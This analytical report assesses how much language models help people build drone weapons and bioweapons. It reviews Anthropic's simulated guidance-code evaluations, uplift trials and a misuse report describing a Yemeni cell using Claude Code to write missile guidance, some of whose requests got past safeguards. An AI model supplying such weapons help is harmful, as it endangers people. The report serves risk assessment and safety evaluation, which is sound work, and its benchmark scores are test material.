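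If large models become practical on drones, their advantage will probably be in judging what the camera shows. Current vision models are fairly good at spotting familiar military equipment, but telling a working tank from a burnt-out one, or a soldier from a civilian, is much harder. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, and American marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Systems that combine images with language-based reasoning might handle such cases better, but Steckler says they are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

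Data is a bottleneck for small vision models. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), Ukraine started from publicly available models, so what was scarce was the footage it trained them on. In September 2026 the British government announced that up to 12 companies would get access to a Ukrainian database with more than 6 million detections of tanks, infantry, aircraft and other objects. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* calls the database "coveted". A language model can help write training software for a vision model, but it can't supply pictures that only an army at war has collected.

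This matters less if the drone only has to track a target that a pilot has already marked, which takes much less data than deciding what to attack.

### How far autonomy has got in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia each build millions of unmanned vehicles a year, and the vast majority are far from autonomous. The most common kinds of autonomy are help with recognising targets, navigation without satellite signals, and terminal guidance like that in NPR's test. Steckler points out that American weapons used all three ideas decades ago. The technology is now cheaper, and one Ukrainian company sells its guidance units for about $300 per drone.

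Even this limited autonomy seems to help a great deal. According to Steckler, a March 2025 CSIS report found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would then need fewer than two drones for each one that arrives, instead of five to ten. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote a CSIS report that month, similarly claims that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, but both figures probably come from the same report, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

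The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Watling and Reynolds's estimate that 60 to 80% of first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets implies that 20 to 40% arrived. From that baseline, the improvement is closer to two- or threefold than fivefold. Reaching a target also doesn't guarantee destroying it, and Steckler notes that precision remains low. Still, either figure would be a large gain at a stage where most drones had been failing, and it came from cheap vision software, with no language model on board. Whether a language model can help someone write such software is a separate question.

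A fully autonomous weapon would find, select and attack a target by itself. Bondar, who used to work in Ukraine's defence ministry and has followed the technology closely, told Nover in March 2025 that full autonomy was "really far" from use at the front (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Her view had changed little by late 2026, when Defense Daily reported her saying that technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise.

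Other accounts mostly agree. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* cites hardware limits and expects full autonomy to remain out of reach. Reports of "unmanned" operations can suggest more autonomy than there was. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* covers one such operation, announced by Ukraine in 2026, and notes that people steered the robots by remote control in a comparable earlier one.

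Some people think Russia is further ahead. *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) claims that Russia and China are already building machines that need no satellite navigation, data links or even instructions. AIN's November 2026 Ukrainian-language investigation, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), cites Ukrainian intelligence that new Russian drones and cruise missiles can search for and choose their own targets. The claim deserves attention because Ukraine can examine the wreckage, but a country under attack also has reasons to stress the threat, and the article's introduction describes this ability in the future tense.

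Demonstrations have gone further than confirmed combat use. In January 2026 a small drone on a Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the mission's limits beforehand and that a pilot stood by without intervening. The model was small enough to run on the drone. However, a snow-covered range with a few objects is close to the easiest setting for such a test.

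An American start-up has tried the same thing with much larger models. Jacobs describes the test in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and passed instructions to models about a tenth that size on a ground vehicle and its drones. One drone then found and destroyed an empty truck. Separate software handled the flying, so the large models took over more of the commander's work than the pilot's. The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development.

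Autonomous target selection isn't new. Since the 1990s Israel has had a weapon, the Harpy, that searches for enemy radars and attacks them without being given their locations. It could do this with the computers of the time because an active radar broadcasts a distinctive signal. A parked truck is harder to identify because it broadcasts no such signal, and telling whose truck it is can be hard even for a person watching it on video.

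## Can a language model write a weapon's guidance software?

Guidance software is the part of a weapons project where a language model could most plausibly stand in for a hard-to-hire expert. The software must cope with wind, differences between airframes, delays in the electronics, jamming, and a target that may move. Anthropic argues that the expertise to do this has historically been scarce and expensive. But the work produces code, which language models write well. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of control engineering, the field that includes guidance, compares the models to "junior control engineers".

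Anthropic calls the shortage of expertise in guidance software a bottleneck and expects models to remove it. The most direct public evidence is the weapons half of its September 2026 evaluations, which tests whether models can write guidance code that works in simulation. It does not test whether a builder could have got equally good code without a model.

### The simulated drone

In each trial, a model received a written brief and a small drone in a simulation with wind and imperfect sensors. The model wrote the flight code, launched the drone, and got back roughly what a human engineer would have after a test flight, including the result, the flight path and pictures from the onboard camera. It then revised the code and launched again, making 12 launches in total, or 15 in the payload task. Details changed between launches so that a model couldn't memorise one flight, but every model faced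 the same set of variations. Anthropic tested four of its own models and the open-weight Kimi K3.

The first task was terminal guidance. The drone started in the air, a few hundred metres from a vehicle already marked in the first camera image, and the code had to track the vehicle and steer the drone into it. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked car in conspicuous colours on 80% of launches, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 53% for Mythos 5. Opus 5's hit rate fell to 47% when the car drove at road speed, and to 30% when roadside clutter and changes of speed were added. When the car was a drab colour, Opus 5 hit it 8% of the time and the other models never did. No model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

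Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of 540 launches, or about 108 times, and 48 of those hits came from the easiest setting. The average therefore depends heavily on how many hard settings Anthropic included, and it is a poor guide to how the software would do against any particular target.

The rates also include each model's early launches, when its code was still untested. A model that missed twice and then hit ten times in a row would score 83%, although its finished software had never missed. So the final code's hit rate may be higher, at least in the easier settings. The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic ran only five trials per setting and launches within a trial share much of their code. The gap between the two Mythos models could easily be luck.

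In the second task, the drone had to find a target somewhere ahead of it and drop three dummy payloads. Anthropic counted a flight as successful if the median miss was within five metres. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed essentially every drop on a stationary bullseye, and Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights. Camouflage mattered less than in the first task, perhaps because five metres is a more forgiving standard than a collision. Mythos Preview succeeded on 53% of flights against a camouflaged car that zigzagged among obstacles. Wind was a bigger problem, and with gusts and a weaving target, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights, Mythos 5 on 7% and Mythos Preview on 4%.

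The third task was to fly a route while satellite navigation failed or gave false positions. The models had 12 flights to develop their code, and Anthropic then scored it on five new ones, so this task measured the finished software. With accurate signals, every model except Claude Sonnet 5 usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signals disappeared on the final approach, Opus 5 typically ended up 15 to 20 metres away, though about a third of its flights ended within five metres. Spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false signals, was harder. All the models did badly when the false position drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

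| Task and setting | Best model | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a parked, conspicuous car | 80% | 15% |
| Hitting a car at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| Hitting a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 1.6% |
| Payload on a stationary target | nearly 100% | 83% |
| Payload on a slowly moving target | 77% | 53% |
| Payload on a weaving target in gusts | 28% | almost none |
| Navigation with honest satellite signals | within a metre or two | similar |
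| Navigation when signals disappear | about a third of flights within 5 m | over 100 m off |
| Navigation with slowly drifting false signals | poor | over 100 m off |

Judging by these scores, someone who loses access to Claude and switches to Kimi K3 would still get useful help with a stationary target but little with a moving vehicle or a jammed signal. Anthropic warns against relying on this gap for safety, since open-weight models have caught up before.

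### A floor or a ceiling?

Anthropic thinks the results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without internet access, a library of complete solutions, or a person studying the flight data. Anthropic says a human partner with web research and real test flights could help fix most of the weaker models' mistakes.

*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. It gave three newer Claude models an hour to write control software for simulated machines, none of them weapons, ranging from a pendulum to a walking humanoid robot. On the task of making the humanoid move fast, the models passed in 2 of 10 sessions when they started from an empty file and in 7 of 9 when they started from working software for a slower speed. A real builder can usually start from existing code, so a test that begins with an empty file probably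 understates what a person and a model could do together. But the existing code explains some of the better result, and the builder might have had that code without the model.

Other results from the same study suggest that success in simulation can be misleading. Of the 330 sessions, 115 failed, and in 42 of those the software had passed the model's last check on five practice cases before failing on 40 new ones. In three humanoid sessions, the software performed as well as software trained by trial and error, but all three programs failed when the simulated motors were 20% weaker.

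The fragility partly reflects what the models were asked to do. When the task also required the humanoid to cope with changes like these, two of nine sessions succeeded. Most still failed, but the result suggests that someone who knows which problems to expect can get sturdier software by asking for it. An experienced engineer is more likely than a novice to know this, so the human partner in Anthropic's argument may have to be fairly skilled.

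Holder reached a similar view of the models' weaknesses in *DroneBench*, before Anthropic published its tests. He thinks the models already have the necessary knowledge but lack reliability over long pieces of work. Holder, an aerospace engineer who works on autonomous systems, wrote four tasks that covered the main parts of a drone's control software. Recent models passed more than half of the time, and Claude's pass rate rose from about 20% to 60% in three months. The benchmark is private, so others can't easily check it, and Holder calls it in some sense the easiest possible version.

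The simplified graphics in Anthropic's tests make the results harder to interpret in either direction. Real scenes are messier, so code that recognises a simulated car may fail on a real one. But vehicles are easier to camouflage in a simulation, and real drones can carry better cameras. Some drones also have a separate component that tracks the target, which Anthropic says would remove the main cause of failure in its harder settings. A group that could buy such a component wouldn't need a language model to solve that problem, which is another reason not to read the low scores as a limit on what attackers can do.

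The argument that the simulated scores are a floor is convincing for work inside the simulator, because the same models would almost certainly score higher with a competent partner and some existing code. But the scores may not be a floor for real weapons, since real flights add problems the simulation left out.

If the scores are a lower bound on the model's ability, a group that already has drones and conspicuous targets can get adequate guidance software, and its next obstacle will be something else, such as getting parts or finding the target. If the software mostly fails outside the simulator, guidance may still be the bottleneck, but the language model doesn't remove it. High scores are therefore evidence that the model contributes a lot to guidance, and also that guidance will soon stop holding the project back.

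### From simulation to a real drone

Anthropic ran its weapons tests only in simulation, and no independent group seems to have repeated them. But researchers have tested code written by language models in real flight in harmless projects. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes a drone control platform coded entirely by a model and demonstrated on a real drone in flight. The platform handles maps, mission planning and flight data. This is evidence that models can write working drone software, but it doesn't show that they can write software that steers a drone into a moving object.

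*Fly-by-Code* (2026) tested whether coding agents (language models that write and run programs) could develop software for a drone that handles objects. The agents improved the programs in simulation. The programs then ran on the physical drone with no changes to their source code and repeatedly completed long tasks, even though the scene and the drone's starting position varied. Success in simulation can therefore carry over to hardware. The simulator and the drone shared a software interface, which helped, but someone had to build it first. The objects also did not try to evade the drone, as a weapon's target might.

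A test in an office was less successful. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the company worked with Andon Labs, which builds tests of AI agents, to find out whether models could write software that lets a small drone find and follow a person indoors. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts:

- build a map of the office from video
- work out where the drone is on the map
- fly between rooms
- recognise the person from a reference photograph
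- follow them

It then tested 15 models from three developers on simulated versions of each part. For comparison, its own staff had written software for each part with help from coding agents. The staff know AI but aren't full-time roboticists, and their software completed the whole job on a real drone.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, beat the comparison software on every part except the map. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the comparison software did. But mistakes in its map caused errors in its position estimate and route, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. It never managed to fly between rooms by itself.

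As in the chain of probabilities, four good parts didn't make a working system. Anthropic calls the map "the missing piece" and expects the whole task to be within reach once a model can make one. That seems plausible for an office but may be optimistic for harder places, where solving one problem tends to reveal another. The drone also flew slowly, in a single office with few people in it.

The office test also showed a gap between a model's best work and its usual work. In ten simulations, Fable 5 matched the comparison software at least once on four of the five parts, but its average result matched the software's on only three. Anthropic estimates that models can do something consistently about six months after they can do it occasionally. This gap may not matter much to someone writing guidance software, since they can ask for ten versions and keep the best. But they have to be able to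 tell which version is best, and with real drones that takes many flights.

These results apply to models that write software before a flight, not to models that steer during it. When a reader asked in a discussion under Andon Labs' *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* whether the fixed sequence of steps was necessary, the reply was that letting a model choose each movement made the drone far too slow to follow anyone, and that models are "really bad at this". The delay matters little when the model only writes the software beforehand.

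### Compared with what?

Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't measure uplift directly. It gives no score for a human engineer in the same simulator, or for a hobbyist adapting free software, so the 80% strike rate has no baseline.

Much of the software needed is already available for free. Anthropic's simulated drone ran existing hobbyist firmware, the low-level software that keeps a drone stable, so the models only had to write the layer above it. Open-source autopilots can also fly a drone along a planned route. According to JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance*, the cell in Yemen whose guided rocket apparently failed its field test had Claude adapt an open-source autopilot.

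Holder doubts that the expertise is as scarce as Anthropic suggests. He describes the field as "not that hard", because the necessary knowledge takes up a few hundred lines of well-documented code, while biology can take years in a laboratory. He thinks a sufficiently motivated attacker could have written guidance software in 2022. If he is right, the software wasn't much of a bottleneck for such an attacker, and a model mainly saves time.

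Holder may be underestimating the difficulty, as experts often do in their own field. Most of his tasks took him an hour or two, but a beginner could need weeks or fail completely. He thinks models could straightforwardly help non-experts. He also doesn't expect simple methods to handle recognising targets or steering by camera. Anthropic's first task required those abilities, and the models' results got much worse as the vehicle became harder to see. The two views are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. With or without a language model, keeping a drone stable and flying it to a point is fairly easy, but following an uncooperative target by camera is hard.

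The models did best in settings where people already have alternatives, which weakens claims of large uplift. Autopilots fly routes when satellite signals are reliable, Islamic State dropped munitions from hobby drones years before these models existed, and a Ukrainian company sells ready-made guidance units for a few hundred dollars. Better software would help an attacker most in harder settings with jamming, camouflage or decoys, where the models mostly failed.

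A Ukrainian company won't knowingly sell guidance software to a terrorist, and free software still needs somebody who can adapt it to an unfamiliar machine. A language model may be most useful for that adaptation, particularly to a group that has hardware but no programmer. Anthropic's tests provide little evidence about this, because every model received a simulated drone already set up to run its code.

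## What do controlled trials of uplift show?

An uplift trial has a comparison group, which the simulated drone flights lacked. Researchers give some participants a language model and the others only a baseline resource, usually the internet, then compare how well the two groups do the same work. Most published trials concern biology. They tend to find large gains when participants answer questions on a computer, mixed results when they write plans, and small or uncertain gains when they work in a laboratory.

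### How an uplift trial works

A trial should assign access to the model at random. If participants could choose, the more confident ones might pick the model, and the trial would partly measure confidence. With random assignment, the only systematic difference between the groups is access to the model. A statistical test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

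The comparison group sets the baseline for measuring uplift, so a poor choice can make the result hard to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned a biological weapon with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish this because nobody worked without a model. At most it could show that Beam provides little uplift beyond what Kimi K3 provides, and even that is uncertain because Reflection says the sample was small and contained a significant outlier.

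Many trials measure uplift by asking participants for a written plan, which experts then grade. This costs little and lets researchers study projects that no one is allowed to carry out, but the graders have to guess whether the plan would work. A plan that looks complete can still fail because of a missing detail or poor manual skill, and graders can't tell from it whether its writer has the tacit knowledge to follow it. Language models are also very good at producing complete, fluent text, so a model may raise the plan's grade more than the participant's chance of success.

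A physical result is stronger evidence because what participants make either works or doesn't. But researchers can only test harmless substitutes this way, and they have to choose a task of suitable difficulty, because they learn little about the model if almost everyone fails with or without it.

### Two early trials

In 2024 RAND, an American think tank, published a trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. But with 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a large effect.

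OpenAI's trial the same year compared the internet alone with the internet plus GPT-4 in 100 participants, half of them experts and half students. According to Gupta and colleagues, who review both trials, OpenAI found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction is necessary because a researcher who tests twenty measures should expect about one to look significant by luck.

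Both results concern models that are now obsolete, so they are mainly of historical interest.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial so far in physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who attended 39 four-hour sessions at a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

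Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. After an exercise in handling liquids, participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and take a measurement. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

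Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more favorable one after seeing the data. They measured the share of participants who completed the core sequence of tasks with cells, DNA and virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With only nine successes among 153 people, this result is very imprecise. One more success in the model group would have given the two groups the same number of successes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

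Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 people. After seeing how few succeeded, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The odds in the internet group were 5 to 71, so doubling them would mean a success rate of about 12% in the model group, or nine or ten people, and tripling them would mean about 17%, or 13 people. The trial would therefore probably have missed a near doubling in the number of successful novices, and it had about a one-in-four chance of missing an increase to 2.6 times as many.

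A bigger trial or an easier task would have made a difference between the groups easier to detect. With 6.6% of the internet group succeeding, researchers would need more than 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate. If 30% of the internet group succeeded, they would need about 40 in each.

Results for the separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the model group reached that point. So the models seem to have helped people start and make progress, but didn't clearly help them finish.

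Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They found an 86% probability that the effect is positive, and that a very large effect is unlikely. This analysis deserves somewhat less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

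A 1.42-fold gain at each of three independent stages would almost triple the overall chance of success. But the estimate for the core sequence in the same analysis is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the gains don't seem to have compounded like this. One likely reason is that the models helped most clearly with growing cells, which was not the bottleneck, since more than half of the internet group managed it anyway. Few people in either group completed the DNA and virus tasks, and the models often gave wrong answers about the DNA. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate as everyone else.

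The trial also complicates the argument from tacit knowledge. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet over half the novices taught themselves to do it from the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Video can apparently convey some practical skills that are hard to describe in writing.

It is unclear whether better use of the models would have changed the result. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and everyone received only four hours of training in using such models. But the heaviest users did no better than the rest at growing cells.

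The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real group would have to obtain in secret, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study in the evenings, ask an expert or continue after eight weeks. The models dated from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

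Smaller laboratory trials do little to settle whether models provide uplift. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared five people who had a model with five who did not. The results tended to favour the model group, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion. Anthropic tested eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

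### Trials on a computer

The gains look much larger when participants do no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did one long task each.

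Zhang and colleagues report that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, or 3.4-fold. The table compares some of their results with those from the laboratory. The first four rows show average scores, and the last two show the share of people who succeeded.

| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
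| Virology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A programming task in biology (Zhang and colleagues) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long design task with the key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

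The main reason for the difference is probably that a language model can do a written test by itself. On many of the tests, models working alone scored higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%, so a novice who copied that model's answers would have beaten most of those who used their own judgment. Uplift on a written test therefore partly measures how willing people are to defer to the model. In laboratory work such as growing cells, a novice who defers to the model still has to carry out the physical steps.

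A written question also needs only one right answer, while laboratory work needs a long series of correct steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. And the trial's questions came from tests designed to be hard to answer from ordinary sources, which keeps the baseline low.

For the design task in the fourth row, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. They suspect that the paper gave participants the information they would otherwise have had to find. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But it is consistent with a model adding less when people already have the right document.

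Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with model assistance beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison is rough because the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts the two trials in the same way and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of physical work alone.

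Models can also do better in text than in a physical setting. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in everyday situations, first described in words and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the text versions, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. This is a further reason not to judge physical ability from written answers, though the experiments don't measure uplift, since they concerned safety and were designed to bring out failures.

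### Trials with written plans

Trials of written plans also involve only text, but their results are less consistent. In 2025 Anthropic ran trials on plans for acquiring biological weapons, with eight to ten people in each condition, and reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. With groups this small, one or two unusually good or bad plans could change the ratio considerably. Zhang and colleagues say that such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

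Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial and found much less uplift. They had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots. The nuclear scenario involved stealing and smuggling material, not building a bomb. One group used an unreleased language model from the start, and another had only internet search. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model's help.

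Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, raised a grade by at least a tenth of its scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the uplift in radiological plans met this standard. The company then trained the model further, added filters and tested it again, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field. Yet in three of the four fields, people who received this instruction did not write materially better plans than people with a search engine. Expert-level instruction from a model can evidently add little, either because the information was available elsewhere or because the people receiving it couldn't use it.

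Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the four extra hours of work. The extra time could explain why the revised chemical plans improved on some practical measures, even though the model did not produce material uplift in plans written from scratch. The strict standard, on the other hand, can understate the model's effect by missing modest but real gains. With 35 to 49 people in each group, a finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out a smaller uplift.

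All of these grades are still predictions. Nobody carried out the plans, and Gupta and colleagues call this their most fundamental limitation.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the nearest thing to an official international assessment of this evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not establish that the models gave such help. The laboratory results show that small trials can rule out very little, so "could not rule out" may reflect the limits of the testing as much as the abilities of the models. Bengio and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence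 dilemma", because acting early may mean adopting measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

### The robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested a harmless task that is closer to the hardware and sensing work of a guided weapon. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude and the other had only the internet. Each had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

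The teams first drove the robot with its ordinary controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, the robot had to find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

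Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Several methods were available online, but wrong information there led the team without Claude to reject the easiest one. That team still had no connection at lunchtime, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. It got usable lidar data only near the end of the day. Without the hint, the gap between the teams would probably have been larger.

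Claude did not speed up every task. The team without it wrote its steering program faster, though the program was harder to use. That team was also quicker to work out how to track the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Despite Claude's help, it trained its software to recognise a green ball, which proved hard to see on green artificial grass.

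The trial had eight participants, but the members of each team worked together, so the effective sample size was two. If Claude had made no difference, the team with it would still have been faster about half the time. The people on the other team also used Claude every day and said it felt strange to work without it, so programmers used to working unaided might have done better. The result is still believable because observers could see where the team without Claude got stuck and how Claude helped the other team avoid the same problem.

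In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second round in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Ilie and colleagues left out the parts that required a person to hold a controller and averaged the model's times over three trials.

| | Team without Claude (2025) | Team with Claude (2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 alone (2026) |
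|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four plus one more | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Robot fetches the ball by itself | No | No | No |

The second round had no new human participants, so it is not an uplift trial, but it suggests that the uplift measured in 2025 is out of date. A person who couldn't program the robot at all could now get most of the work done in minutes by approving the model's commands.

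It also shows a bottleneck moving. In 2025 the hard part was connecting to unfamiliar hardware. A year later that took minutes, and the hard part was nudging a rolling ball in the right direction, which requires the robot to detect and correct each small error immediately. People with a controller learned to do this with practice. Claude got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough. A researcher with more robotics experience was still able to program the whole task, which the model could not do.

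Neither round required anyone to design or build a machine, and the robot came with its own software for walking.

### From biology to machines

Public trials of people building or guiding mechanical devices seem to be rare, and Project Fetch is the closest to one among the trials described here. Results from biology can only partly substitute for them.

The laboratory trial's lessons about method carry over best. A trial with machines would need a task that a fair share of the comparison group can complete, or it would have too few successes to compare, as the laboratory trial did with nine among 153 people. It should also record how far people get, because measuring partial progress in the laboratory trial showed effects that did not appear in the main measure.

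The size of the uplift carries over less well. Guidance software is code, so writing it resembles the computer tasks on which Zhang and colleagues found large gains. A novice with a good model would probably write far better control software than a novice with a search engine. It is unknown how much of that advantage would remain in a real flight.

Manufacture resembles laboratory work, but may be easier for a model to assist. A builder can often see or measure what is wrong with a cracked or badly fitting part and describe it to the model. In the laboratory, by contrast, cells can die for reasons a novice can't see, and a new attempt may take days. But machine builders already have plenty of videos, kits and hobby forums, so a model has less to add. A modest gain seems the best guess for manufacture, but no one has yet run the trial that would test it.

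A more serious gap is that all the recent trials of biology and written plans tested novices, because companies and governments worry most about models helping people build weapons they could not have built otherwise. The review of AI and biosecurity suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more, since they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of the models, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference. No trial described here measures how much a current model would help skilled people like the weapons builders in Anthropic's misuse report.

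## What have people building weapons used language models for?

The closest evidence on how much a language model helps skilled weapons builders comes from people caught using one. Governments and UN panels usually reconstruct such projects afterwards from recovered hardware and public sources, but an AI company can read the builders' requests to its model. In its misuse report of September 2026, Anthropic describes six cases of conventional-weapons work that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

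| Case | What the users already had | What Claude did | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, guided weapons | Rocket hardware, somewhere to test it | Guidance software, simulations | A test flight, apparently failed |
| Russia, drone swarm | Electronics, rented computing, technical training | Most of the swarm's software | Tests on real circuit boards |
| China, torpedo defence | Apparently, links to a defence manufacturer | Specification, proposal, some aiming software | Documents and draft code |
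| China, electronic warfare | Links to military research, their own language model | Software for choosing and ranking targets | Twelve versions, no reported use |
| Russia, procurement | A job at a design bureau, customers | Supplier research, letters, tender documents | At least one order reportedly shipped |
| China, intelligence | A three-person team, databases | Research and briefings | Finished reports |

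Anthropic banned the accounts in all six cases. None of the four projects to develop weapons or weapon software is known to have stopped because the builders gave up or ran out of parts, so nobody can tell from these cases which obstacle would have stopped them.

### The cell in northern Yemen

The cell was working on three weapons at once. The first was a guided rocket with a cheap flight computer and automatic homing in the final phase. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. The third was a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

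The cell's members used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the first one's work. The copies adapted existing autopilot software, wrote code to control the vehicle and estimate its position, and simulated its flight. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

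The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. Anthropic infers that the test failed, since the users came back within hours to ask Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

The failed test is weak evidence about Claude's code. The guidance software may have been wrong, but the fault could also have been in the motor, a sensor or a loose joint, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which. Well-funded professionals fail early tests too, as Livermore's designers did. The cell's quick return to Claude is more informative, because it shows the cell using a model to learn from a physical test, which was only a theoretical possibility in the historical cases.

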